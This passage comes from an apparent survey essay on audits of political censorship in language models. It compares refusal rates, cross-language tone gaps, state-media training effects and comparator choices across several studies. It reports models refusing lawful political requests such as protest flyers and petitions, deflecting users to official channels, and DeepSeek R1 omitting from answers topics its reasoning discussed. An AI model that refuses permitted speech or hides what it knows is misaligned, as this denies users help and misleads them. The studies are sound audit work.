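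V-Dem's researchers replied in the same year that objective indicators miss much of what modern autocrats do, and that the data offer little evidence that experts have become harsher. A ruler can hold elections on schedule while his allies buy up the television stations, so a count of electoral defeats could plausibly miss the early stages of a decline. The dispute also applies to Freedom House, whose *Freedom in the World 2026* reports a twentieth consecutive year of global decline, with losses in 54 countries and gains in 35. Freedom House requires its analysts to tie most changes to specific events, which makes a change of mood alone less likely to lower a score, but the analysts still decide which events are serious enough to justify deducting a point.

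## What follows when an audit borrows a freedom ranking as its yardstick?

Two audits published in 2026 use these scores to study how language models treat different governments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* sorts ten countries into two groups, partly by Freedom House status, and reports that models refuse more often to criticize governments that punish criticism. Waight and colleagues compare RSF's scores with the tone of models' answers about 37 countries. They find that where the press is less free, models describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. The Board's result would hold even if Freedom House's scores had large errors, because the two groups are so far apart. Waight and colleagues' result depends more on RSF's scores, and also on English as a baseline.

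### Flyers and limericks about ten governments

The Oversight Board is a group of experts who review Meta's content decisions, funded by a trust that Meta cannot revoke. One of the ten models tested was Meta's, but the company had no role in the study. In March 2026 the Board sent the models requests in English from an internet address in Australia. Two kinds of request asked for criticism of a target, one through a protest flyer and the other through a satirical limerick. The four targets in each country were a named leader, a high office, an institution such as the House of Lords, and the government as a whole. Each request was sent five times, so each model received 200 requests for criticism about each group of countries.

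To count as restrictive, a country needed a law that penalizes criticism of the authorities and evidence that the authorities enforce it. The Board treated Freedom House's scores as a sign of enforcement. It chose Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, all rated Not Free. The permissive countries were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which are all rated Free and either have no such law or hardly enforce it.

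On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about restrictive countries and 14% of those about permissive ones. The Board counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal, so these figures include some soft forms of information control. The odds ratio calculated from the raw averages, (0.34/0.66)/(0.14/0.86), is about 3.2. The Board's statistical model gives 8.6 because it estimates the change within a single AI model, while the raw averages mix models that refuse often with models that never refuse. The confidence interval is wide, from 2.75 to 27.1, partly because there are only ten countries.

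| Model | Refusals, permissive countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The overall averages describe few of these models well. Three showed almost no difference between the groups, and Google's two models behaved quite differently from each other. The other two models were GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1, which refused more than half of the requests even about permissive countries.

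The results for individual leaders do not follow Freedom House's scores closely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. It refused four of five flyers against Turkey's President Erdogan and the same number against Taiwan's President Lai, although Freedom House rates Turkey Not Free and Taiwan among the freest countries in Asia. Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdogan and four of five against the Saudi crown prince, but none against Xi or the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal penalties and lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch, in almost all its responses about the Thai and Cambodian kings.

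Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten countries, above one of the restrictive ones. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other permissive countries. Taiwan's speech laws cannot explain this. A more likely reason is that the models treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject because of its dispute with China. The Board's breakdown for Taiwan seems to mislabel some rows, since it lists Gemini 3 Flash refusals that never happened according to the text, but the Claude figures match the text.

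The Board also asked the models for yes-or-no opinions, such as whether the user should support a leader. The models refused 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive countries. The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval for the odds ratio, 0.43 to 1.80, is consistent with a moderate effect in either direction. When the models did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. The Board classed saying there were no good reasons to protest as favourable to the government. Yet 57% of such answers about restrictive countries cited risk in their reasoning, against 12% for permissive countries. Many of them therefore read more like a warning to the user than praise for the regime.

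The Board calls the pattern a possible "censorship-by-proxy" but says it cannot determine the cause, which could be the training text, post-training, deliberate restrictions or some combination. In *An Export We Don’t Want*, Suzor, a member of the Board who helped lead the study, writes that inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects. The models' own explanations do little to identify the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said that it would not criticize any political leader, yet it wrote flyers against Trump. Under the strict definition, the study therefore found information control but did not establish censorship. It also used only two wordings to request criticism, and the Board warns against drawing firm conclusions about any particular model version.

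### How much the sort depends on Freedom House

Thailand has 33 points out of 100 in Freedom House's 2026 edition, the most of the five restrictive countries. Turkey has 32, according to JAMnews' *Armenia and Georgia rated 'partly free' in updated Freedom House report*. Under Freedom House's formula, a country needs at least 62 points to be rated Free (36 for political rights and 26 for civil liberties), so at least 29 points separate the restrictive group from the Free one. Some gaps are much wider, since Taiwan has 93 points and Japan has 96, according to Taiwan News.

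Even if Freedom House favours American allies, it would have to raise an ally's score by 29 points to move that country from one group to the other. The favouritism would also raise scores in both groups, because Thailand and Turkey are treaty allies of the United States and Saudi Arabia is a close partner.

RSF's index would produce the same two groups with a smaller gap between them. In RSF's *Rangliste der Pressefreiheit 2026* (2026), Chile is the lowest-ranked permissive country, at 70th, and Thailand is the highest-ranked restrictive one, at 92nd. RSF downgraded Thailand to "difficult" only in 2026, when it fell seven places, according to Thai PBS World's *Thai press freedom on the slide*. An auditor who had relied on RSF's labels a year earlier might have left Thailand out of the restrictive group.

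A mistake of that size would not overturn the result. If Thailand's refusal rate equals its group's average of 34%, moving it to the permissive group would raise that group's average to (5 × 14 + 34)/6 = 17.3%, still about half the rate for the remaining restrictive countries. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. All five restrictive countries had higher refusal rates than Chile, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and four also had higher rates than Taiwan. Of the 252 ways to label five of the ten countries "restrictive", only two would separate the refusal rates at least this well.

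The Board's report does not repeat the analysis with another organization's index. The Board consulted two reports, *Freedom in the World* and *Freedom on the Net*, but Freedom House publishes both, and they probably share much of its outlook. A second index would matter more if the Board added countries from the middle of the scale to see whether refusals rise steadily as freedom declines. RSF distinguishes between the media of Hungary and India much more clearly than Freedom House does, so with such countries included, the choice of index could determine whether the trend appears.

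### Danger to the protester

Replacing the index would not address other differences between the groups, above all the danger of protesting. The Oversight Board's flyer request begins "There is a protest in", followed by the country's name. A model may refuse to write a flyer against the Thai king because a user in Bangkok would risk prison.

The Board describes demonstrators in Brisbane who want flyers about events in China or Saudi Arabia, and *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) repeats the example as a reason for concern. But the prompts placed the protest in the criticized country and never mentioned Australia. Although they were sent from an Australian internet address, a model normally receives only the text of a request. An auditor could test the Brisbane case by adding the city to the prompt. If refusals about Thailand then fell to the level for the United Kingdom, concern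 for the user's safety would be the likely cause of the original refusals. If they did not, models would be denying people in a free country help with lawful speech, as the Board fears.

Limericks offer a partial test of the safety explanation, since a limerick does not imply that anyone will join a street protest. Most models refused limericks less often than flyers, which fits that explanation, but the difference could also be because a flyer is more political than a comic poem.

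The groups also differ in wealth. All five permissive countries are high-income economies, while Cambodia and Thailand are not. Adding the United Arab Emirates, which is rich but 158th in RSF's ranking, and Ghana, which is much poorer but 39th, would help separate the effects of wealth from those of restrictions on speech.

### One question in two languages

Waight and colleagues measured tone instead of refusals. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their main language, so that text in the language comes mostly from that country's media. This rule excludes widely shared languages such as Spanish and Arabic. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet with 6,051 prompts about leaders, institutions and countries, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*.

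Each model answered in English and in the local language. The researchers translated the answers so that a model judge could compare the pair in one language, then repeated the comparison in the other. As their online *Cross-National Audit* explains, the judge decided which answer reflected more positively on the leader, institution or country in question. The score is

score = comparisons won by the local-language answer / all comparisons

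A score of 50% means no difference in tone. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 75% for countries in RSF's worst category and 54% for those in its best, according to *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In some countries with a very free press, scores were slightly below 50%, meaning the models were a little more critical of the government in the country's own language.

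A correlation across countries cannot show that state media caused the difference, and the paper itself calls this result "correlational", as Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* notes. Waight and colleagues therefore examined one case, China, in more detail. State-coordinated material made up only a small part of the Chinese training text they searched, but its share was far higher for political subjects, reaching 24% among documents that mention the Communist Party's plenums, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*

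To check that commercial models had learned from such text, the researchers gave them the first halves of 1,000 distinctive phrases from state media and 1,000 from the general web. The models completed 3–10% of the state phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as the general ones. *Memorization Evidence* reports higher rates for newer models. Completing a phrase shows that a model has seen it, but not that the phrase affected its opinions.

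Further training of Meta's open model Llama 2 provides the missing causal evidence. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 state-scripted articles, it described China as a democracy. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* compares three kinds of training text: scripted news, other state-controlled media and general Chinese web pages. All three made the model's answers more favourable to China, and scripted news had the largest effect. The increase from general web pages suggests that part of the effect comes from Chinese-language text in general, though those pages also contain some state media.

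Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* acknowledges that its experiment probably exaggerates the effect in commercial models, because a model gives extra weight to what it learned last. The experiment shows that the added training text can change a model's answers, but not how much of the gap in ChatGPT or Claude that text explains.

Human raters also found the gap in commercial models, so it is not an artifact of using models as judges. Nine annotators compared answers without knowing which language each had come from, and judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For other countries, they judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable in only 52.8%. The other countries serve as an important control, because if answers were simply more polite in Chinese, they would have been more favourable to every country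 by about the same amount.

### The rerun on newer models

The four models in the cross-national audit were largely obsolete by the time Nature published the paper in May 2026, so Waight and colleagues repeated the work with newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The main findings held. A panel of six judges from several companies judged most of the newer models, which was an improvement on the original audit, where OpenAI's GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Claude 3 Opus judged Anthropic's.

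The rerun also treats refusals differently. The original audit sent them to the judge, and they usually lost to a real answer. The rerun leaves out any prompt that a model refused in either language. The *Cross-National Audit* reports that this removed 2.5% of the cross-national prompts for GPT-5.5 but at least 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Leaving out refusals can change the result considerably. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 prompts in the local language only, and its local-language answer wins 49 of the other 70 comparisons. Without the refusals, the score is 49/70 = 70%, a clear lean towards the government. If every refusal counts as a loss, the score is 49/100 = 49%, almost no lean. The rerun therefore measures only the tone of answers that models gave in both languages, and refusals would need a separate count.

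### English as the baseline

Comparing a model with itself in another language removes a difficult question. An auditor who scored only the Turkmen answers would have to decide how favourably a fair writer would describe Turkmenistan's government. In the comparison, the government's actual record affects both answers and cancels:

(r + l) − (r + e) = l − e

A model's answer in either language reflects the record, the model's general habits, and the slant it learned from text in that language. Comparing its local-language and English answers shows only the difference between the two slants, just as comparing two freedom indices shows only the difference between them. A difference of zero therefore means that the local-language answer has the same slant as the English one, which may not be neutral. A gap could come from flattering local text or from hostile English text.

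English text comes largely from American and British media, which have their own habits and blind spots. The flyingpenguin blog post *State media control influences LLMs just look at George Washington* objects that American national narratives shape English-language sources in the same way that state control shapes media elsewhere. This overstates the similarity, since no American ministry scripts the news for hundreds of newspapers. But a free press can still share an outlook, particularly on foreign governments that its own government opposes.

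It is unclear from the Chinese study how much English-language text contributes to the gap. The average gap for other countries was small, but Waight and colleagues report that Chinese answers about Russia and North Korea were also more favourable than English ones. This may be because Chinese state media treat these neighbours gently or because English-language media treat them harshly. A second baseline would help to decide. If Turkmen answers about Turkmenistan were also more favourable than Japanese and Portuguese ones, hostility in English text could not be the main explanation.

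The English baseline also fails for a model whose answers favour a government in both languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score for China is only 59%, according to the companion site's *Model Audit*, because its English answers are already strongly pro-China, describing the Chinese legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". The language gap alone would make it look closer to neutral than models whose English answers criticize Beijing.

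For this reason the researchers added a *Cross-Model Audit*, which also compares different models in the same language. It treats nine models in two languages as 18 players in a tournament and gives each a strength s. The probability that the judge finds player i more favourable to China than player j is

P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which can also rank chess players from their results. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average player, so it would give the more favourable answer about 98% of the time against an average opponent. The zero point is the average of the 18 players, not any single language or model. Adding several more Chinese models would move that average towards Beijing and make DeepSeek look less extreme, without changing its distance from GPT-5.5.

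### How much the correlation depends on RSF

The Oversight Board needed an index only to put each country on the correct side of a wide gap. A correlation uses every country's score, including those in the middle, so errors in the scores affect it more. How much this matters depends on whether the errors are random.

Random errors weaken a correlation. If R is the share of the variation in RSF's scores that reflects real differences in press freedom, then

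observed correlation = true correlation × √R

In the rerun, the correlation between press freedom and the tone of local-language answers was −0.89 across 38 countries. A true correlation cannot be stronger than −1, so R must be at least 0.89² = 0.79, which means random errors make up no more than about a fifth of the variation in RSF's scores for these countries. Critics may be right that RSF has misranked a particular country, but scattered mistakes could not have produced this correlation.

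Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can create a correlation. Suppose RSF's score is F + bU, with F again standing for true freedom, U for ties with the United States and b for a bias towards American allies. Suppose also that English text is kinder to those allies by dU. If local-language text had the same slant everywhere, state media would have no effect, yet the covariance between RSF's score and the language gap would be

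−d × [cov(F, U) + b × var(U)]

This is negative if English text favours American allies and those allies have higher RSF scores, whether because they are freer or because RSF is biased. Replacing RSF with an unbiased index would remove only the part that contains b. Removing the rest would require a baseline language that did not favour American allies.

A useful re-analysis would replace RSF's scores with V-Dem's. V-Dem's freedom of expression index covers academic freedom and discussion by ordinary people as well as the press, according to the research organization CNTI. V-Dem's separate measure of government censorship of the media matches Waight and colleagues' hypothesis more closely. A researcher could also repeatedly draw scores from V-Dem's uncertainty ranges and check how often the correlation stays strong, though this would not reveal errors common to both indices.

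The *Cross-National Audit* plots its results only against RSF's index. Its replication archive is public, so someone else could run the comparison with V-Dem without collecting new model responses.

An audit depends even more on RSF if it treats the organization's scores as the correct answers. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025) has models answer RSF's questionnaire, converts the answers into scores by RSF's method and uses RSF's published scores as its "human benchmark". If RSF rates a country's press freedom 5 points too high, a perfectly accurate model will seem to underestimate it by 5 points. The study found the same results without the questions on journalists' safety, but that does not test whether RSF's scores in the other categories are right.

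### Languages with little text

The languages of the 37 countries in Waight and colleagues' audit also differ in how much training text is available. Turkmen, for example, has far fewer speakers and websites than Japanese. A model trained on little Turkmen text may give shorter and vaguer answers in that language, and a vague answer about a harsh government will often sound more favourable than a detailed one. If languages with little text are more common in countries with an unfree press, this could account for part of the correlation. China is evidence that it isn't the whole explanation, since models are trained on a great deal of Chinese text and still show a large gap.

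The Chinese study also suggests how to test the rest. An auditor could ask about Norway's government in Turkmen, Vietnamese and other languages of countries with an unfree press. If answers are vague because there is little training text in a language, they should contain less criticism of Norway's government as well as the local one. If state media causes the favourable tone, that tone should mostly be limited to answers about the government that controls the media, and perhaps its allies.

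## Against what are Chinese and other models compared in studies of censorship?

A model that refuses a third of an auditor's questions about Chinese politics may do so because of censorship, general caution or a lack of information. Researchers try to separate these explanations by comparing its answers with a reference point, called a comparator. Many use other models, usually American ones. Some compare a model with itself, by changing the country in a request or by reading the reasoning behind an answer. Others use a text that sets out what an answer should or should not contain, such as CAISI's list of Communist Party talking points.

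### Chinese and American models on Chinese politics

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations, but in fewer with Baidu's Ernie Bot. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%. Pan and Xu counted a short answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I do not know", so some of these refusals could be due to a lack of information about obscure events, such as a village protest.

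Pan and Xu also counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, for instance that Gao Yu is a journalist the authorities arrested. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's error rate was about 22%, compared with 6–10% for OpenAI's models. BaiChuan's was only 8.3%, but it answered only 39.8% of the questions, and refusals don't count as errors. If the 8.3% is a share of all responses, including refusals, about 21% of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely inaccurate (8.3/39.8).

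Chinese developers might also train on different text, serve users with different wishes or have fewer resources. To test the first possibility, Pan and Xu repeated the questions in English. If Chinese-language text were the main cause, the Chinese models should have refused far less in English. The models did refuse less, but language made much less difference than the model's country of origin.

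The English test is slightly weaker than it looks because some questions are not exact translations. In the supplement to Pan and Xu's paper, the Chinese question about 1989 uses the neutral name "June Fourth incident", while the English one mentions a "massacre". Where the Chinese version says "internet commentators", the English says "50 Cent Party", a mocking name for people paid to post in the government's favour. The harsher English wording may have caused more refusals in English and hidden part of the language effect, but it does not explain why American models answered the same questions.

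Pan and Xu then looked separately at 30 questions they judged less sensitive, including ones about Xi Jinping, the Great Chinese Famine and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They confirmed that Baidu's censored search engine carries information on these topics. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. This is evidence against explaining the gap by a general lack of money or skill, which should affect every topic. It is weaker evidence against explaining it by gaps in the training text, because Chinese websites have written about the topics Baidu covers, so a model that had merely learned from censored text would also do better on these questions.

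Pan and Xu caution that their study does not establish that regulation causes the refusals. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused least of the four Chinese models. Its low refusal rate fits a regulatory cause, but they note that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain it.

The choice of questions limits the comparison further. Pan and Xu based their questions on events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. These sources are good evidence of what Beijing wants to suppress, because two of them record what its censors did. But questions based on them cannot show whether American models withhold more than Chinese ones about American politics. Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023,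 and seven of the nine models also date from that year, so the refusal rates are a poor guide to current products.

### Political figures from many countries

Noels and colleagues asked about 2,371 political figures from around the world rather than using a purely Chinese list. They tested 14 models from the United States, France, Israel, China and Russia, in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. Each prompt was "Tell me about" followed by the person's name. Of the 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals.

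Noels and colleagues divided hard censorship into three forms. In an error refusal, the service returns an error message. In a canned refusal, it returns the same text, word for word, to questions about many different people. In the third form, the model words the refusal itself. To find these refusals, they used a judge model to compare each answer with the person's Wikipedia page and label it a match, a mismatch or a refusal. They discarded mismatches as hallucinations, reasoning that a developer is unlikely to train a model to invent things. They would therefore have discarded the answer about the Japanese nuclear scientist, which Pan and Xu treat as a sign of censorship.

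For soft censorship, a model judge checked whether each description credited the person with advancing certain norms or accused the person of violating them. The norms came from the UN's development goals, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a list of international crimes such as genocide.

Noels and colleagues count an omission only when at least 80% of the models mention the point, a rule that can hide omissions as well as inflate them. Suppose all 14 models describe a Chinese official, and the three Chinese models leave out an accusation that the other 11 include. Only 11 of the 14, or 79%, mention it, so the rule records no omission. The rule is best at detecting when a model leaves out something that other models from the same country include. The results for China are also based on few people, because the models reached the 80% threshold on at least one alleged crime for only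 nine of the 57 figures born there.

Noels and colleagues conclude that censorship is mostly tailored to each provider's domestic audience. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused most often when asked about people born in China, and the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT when asked about people born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Many other models showed no such pattern.

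The evidence for a home effect is stronger for topics than for audiences. If developers were mainly restricting what their own citizens can read, models should refuse most often in their home language. The two Russian models did, but DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic. Gemini's refusals may have nothing to do with the US government, so they are not evidence of censorship in the strict sense.

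### One request set in three places

The results of comparing models depend on which models a researcher includes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, first compared four Chinese and four American models on harmful requests, some political and some not. The gap between the Chinese and American models' refusal rates (Chinese minus American) was 18 percentage points larger on political requests than on the others. But 17 of the 70 possible ways to label four of the eight models "Chinese" and the other four "American" give a difference at least as large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash reduced the difference to about zero.

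Liu and colleagues then compared each model with itself. They wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organizing a petition, and made versions of each set in China, a foreign country and a fictional place. Only the city names and the word for the government changed, for example from Beijing and Shanghai to Washington and Atlanta, or to the invented Kingsport and Fairhaven. Moonshot's Kimi gave detailed advice on organizing a petition when the cities were Canadian, but declined and pointed the user to official channels when they were Chinese.

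| Refusals of requests in English | Set in China | Set in a foreign country | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution cannot explain the difference between the first two columns, because a generally cautious model would refuse political requests regardless of where they were set. Place names alone cannot explain it either, since the refusal rate was nearly the same for fictional cities as for foreign ones. But the danger to the user might explain part of it, as with the Oversight Board's flyers, and the American models also refused more often when the setting was China.

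If the American models' increase measures the effect of that danger, subtracting it leaves the part specific to Chinese models:

(86.1 − 24.0) − (22.9 − 0.0) = 62.1 − 22.9 = 39.2 points

This estimate is rough because Chinese developers might respond more strongly to the same danger, and the American models' refusal rate for foreign requests could not have been lower than 0%. But it is hard to attribute the remaining 39 points to concern for users alone.

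The kinds of requests that Chinese models refused also point to political control. They refused 60% of requests to help organize people but only 33% of requests to express an opinion. American models showed a similar tendency, about half as strong. Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organize even activities that supported the government. Research on Chinese social media has found that censors are likewise more likely to remove posts that could bring people together than posts that criticize officials.

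The home effect was much smaller in Chinese, the language most users in China would write in. The gap between the Chinese and foreign settings shrank by 42 points, to about 20, partly because the models more often deflected, for example by recommending official channels, instead of openly refusing. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting them as failures to help widened the gap in Chinese, but it remained smaller than in English. An auditor who tested only in English would overestimate how differently these models treat China and other countries.

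### China-critical claims and harmless ones

Another way to compare a model with itself is to keep the task the same and change the topic. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models will write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed outlets. A model could do well on this test simply by refusing to write about politics, so the benchmark also includes 50 harmless factual claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the 1989 protests. A model was counted as complying if its post stated the claim at full strength.

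| Model | Harmless claims | China-critical claims | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% | 78 |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 55% | 15 |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% | −14 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are only 14 points apart on the China-critical claims, but their results on the harmless claims show that their low rates have different causes. Haiku often weakened harmless posts by adding advice about journalistic ethics, while V4 Pro handled nearly all of those posts normally and fell short only on the critical ones. GLM 5.2, whose developer Z.ai is also Chinese, dropped by only 7 points, so Chinese origin does not guarantee a large drop.

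This comparison varies how controversial the claims are as well as the country. The harmless claims criticize nobody, whereas the others accuse a government of serious abuses, and a model might treat any such accusation with care. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is not subject to Chinese regulation, still dropped by 18 points. If controversy alone caused a drop of that size in every model, about 60 points of DeepSeek V4 Flash's 78-point drop would remain unexplained. A set of equally serious, well-documented claims against other governments would test this directly, but Quelle and colleagues did not include one.

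The drop also reflects both the model's own behavior and filtering by the service around it. Moonshot's interface blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before Kimi K3 could answer. These blocks account for about 28 of the 76 percentage points by which Kimi fell short of full compliance. Someone who ran the downloaded model without Moonshot's filter might see a considerably smaller drop.

### Two versions of one model's answer

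Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared the final answers of DeepSeek's R1 with the reasoning that the model writes out first. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each one. For each topic they calculated

relevance = (topic words in the answer / topic words in the reasoning) × 100

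If four topic words appear in the reasoning and only one appears in the answer, the relevance is 25. Twelve topics produced an error or a blank response. For another 72 topics, about 11%, the relevance was zero, meaning the reasoning mentioned the topic and the answer did not.

A lack of knowledge cannot explain those 72 cases, because R1 had just written about the topic in its reasoning. This is an advantage over comparisons between models, in which a refusal and a lack of knowledge can look the same. But the method cannot detect anything missing from both the reasoning and the answer. If R1's reasoning already followed the official account of an event, an answer that repeated that account would get a high score.

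An answer can also omit words from the reasoning simply because it is shorter. To check for this, Qiu and colleagues tested 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II and the US Capitol riot, and found no blocked answers and no zero scores. This is weak evidence on its own, because even if the true rate of zero scores were 11%, a set of 20 topics would contain none about one time in ten (0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.10). Relevance scores as a whole were significantly lower for the Chinese topics, which is better evidence.

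Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency" and "objective" often appeared in V3's reply but not in R1's. Because DeepSeek also developed V3, it may leave things out too, and this comparison can't detect omissions that the two models share.

A model's answers can also differ between simplified Chinese characters, which mainland China uses, and traditional ones, which Taiwan and Hong Kong use. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) compared popular chatbots' answers to the same prompts in both scripts. The words and grammar were identical, so translation could not cause a difference. When asked about the Uyghurs in simplified characters, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, but in traditional characters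 it described mass detention and genocide.

Ahmed and colleagues scored the answers with a classifier that is 91% accurate at telling text that has been through Chinese censorship from text that has not. They found signs of what they call censorship bias in every model they tested. The bias probably comes from the training text, since Western developers have no obvious reason to restrict one script. Traditional characters, like English in the audit by Waight and colleagues, are not a neutral baseline. Much of the text written in them comes from Taiwan, whose writers have their own views of Beijing.

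### Lists of key facts

A reference text lets an auditor judge an answer without comparing it to another answer. The text can be an encyclopedia article, a human rights report or the auditor's own list of facts. Such a list helps the auditor find omissions, which are hard to see by comparing models if they all leave out the same fact. But the auditor has to decide which facts to include and how to word them.

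*Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) tests whether a model rates true statements about eight topics that are sensitive in China as more probable than false alternatives written in the style of official narratives. The researchers checked the 31 facts it uses against the BBC, Reuters and academic sources. One model easily passed on a neutral statement that China sent soldiers against civilian protesters in 1989, but failed by a similar margin on a more provocative statement that mainland China censors discussion of the massacre. If the test had included only neutral statements, the model would have looked uncensored.

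A long list can cause the opposite problem, as Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They showed 200 politically sensitive images to seven Chinese models and two others, Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision and Mistral's Pixtral, and listed the facts that a faithful answer about each image should convey. Most requests asked only for a description of the image, but a model that described a man in front of a column of tanks without naming the event would fail.

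About 85% of all answers failed. With Chinese prompts, the two non-Chinese models failed 92% of the time and the Chinese models 84%. A more likely reason for the missing facts than censorship is that models often describe what is visible and leave out the background. An auditor who counted every missing fact as soft censorship would have concluded that Meta and Mistral censor Chinese history more than Chinese companies do.

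For this reason, Yang and colleagues separately judged whether an answer advanced the Chinese government's account, for instance by calling the tanks near Tiananmen Square a "military parade". The Chinese models did so in 12.9% of answers and the two non-Chinese models in 4.0%. The Chinese models' rate was about 3.2 times that of the others when Claude Opus 4.7 judged the answers, but about 1.6 times when GPT-5.5 or three human experts did. With only two non-Chinese models, the difference was also not statistically significant.

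Across four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%, while answers that advanced the official account rose from 4.8% to 33.0%. An auditor who counted only refusals would have reported that Qwen was becoming less censored. The cause of these shifts is uncertain because model size and design also changed between generations.

The origin of a reference text matters more for scoring answers than for choosing topics. Pan and Xu used blocked Wikipedia pages to choose topics, so the selection reflected the Chinese government's own decisions. But to score the answers, they had to decide which facts about each person or event were essential. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why a description of a lawyer must mention his arrest, even though the official could not deny that it happened.

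### Taiwan by three comparators

The same data can support different conclusions about a model, depending on what the model is compared with. Ko put ten questions about Taiwan to each model in Chinese and English. An answer passed if it avoided listed phrases such as "province of China", did not evade the question and acknowledged the Republic of China's sovereignty and self-government. In the table below, the first column of figures gives each model's score in Chinese against this standard. The next column subtracts GPT-5.2's Chinese score from it, and the last subtracts the model's own English score.

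| Model | Passes in Chinese, out of 10 | Difference from GPT-5.2 | Difference from its own English answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | −5 | +4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 5 | −5 | −1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | −8 | +1 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | −10 | 0 |

Qwen3 Max fails every question and differs as much as possible from GPT-5.2, yet it looks perfectly consistent when compared with itself. DeepSeek Chat and MiniMax M2 score the same against the written standard, but DeepSeek does much better in Chinese than in English, while MiniMax does slightly worse in Chinese.

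If an official in Beijing scored the same answers the opposite way, Qwen3 Max would get 10 and GPT-5.2 would get 0, so the differences between models would stay the same size but change sign.

Ko suggests that DeepSeek's worse results in English may reflect deliberate propaganda aimed at foreigners, but ten questions are weak evidence for this. If the results for four of them differed between languages, all four would favor the same language by chance one time in eight. A simpler possible explanation is that Ko wrote the Chinese questions in traditional characters, which Ahmed and colleagues found elicit answers less like censored text. Repeating the questions in simplified characters would show whether DeepSeek's advantage in Chinese disappears.

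### American and European models on their own countries

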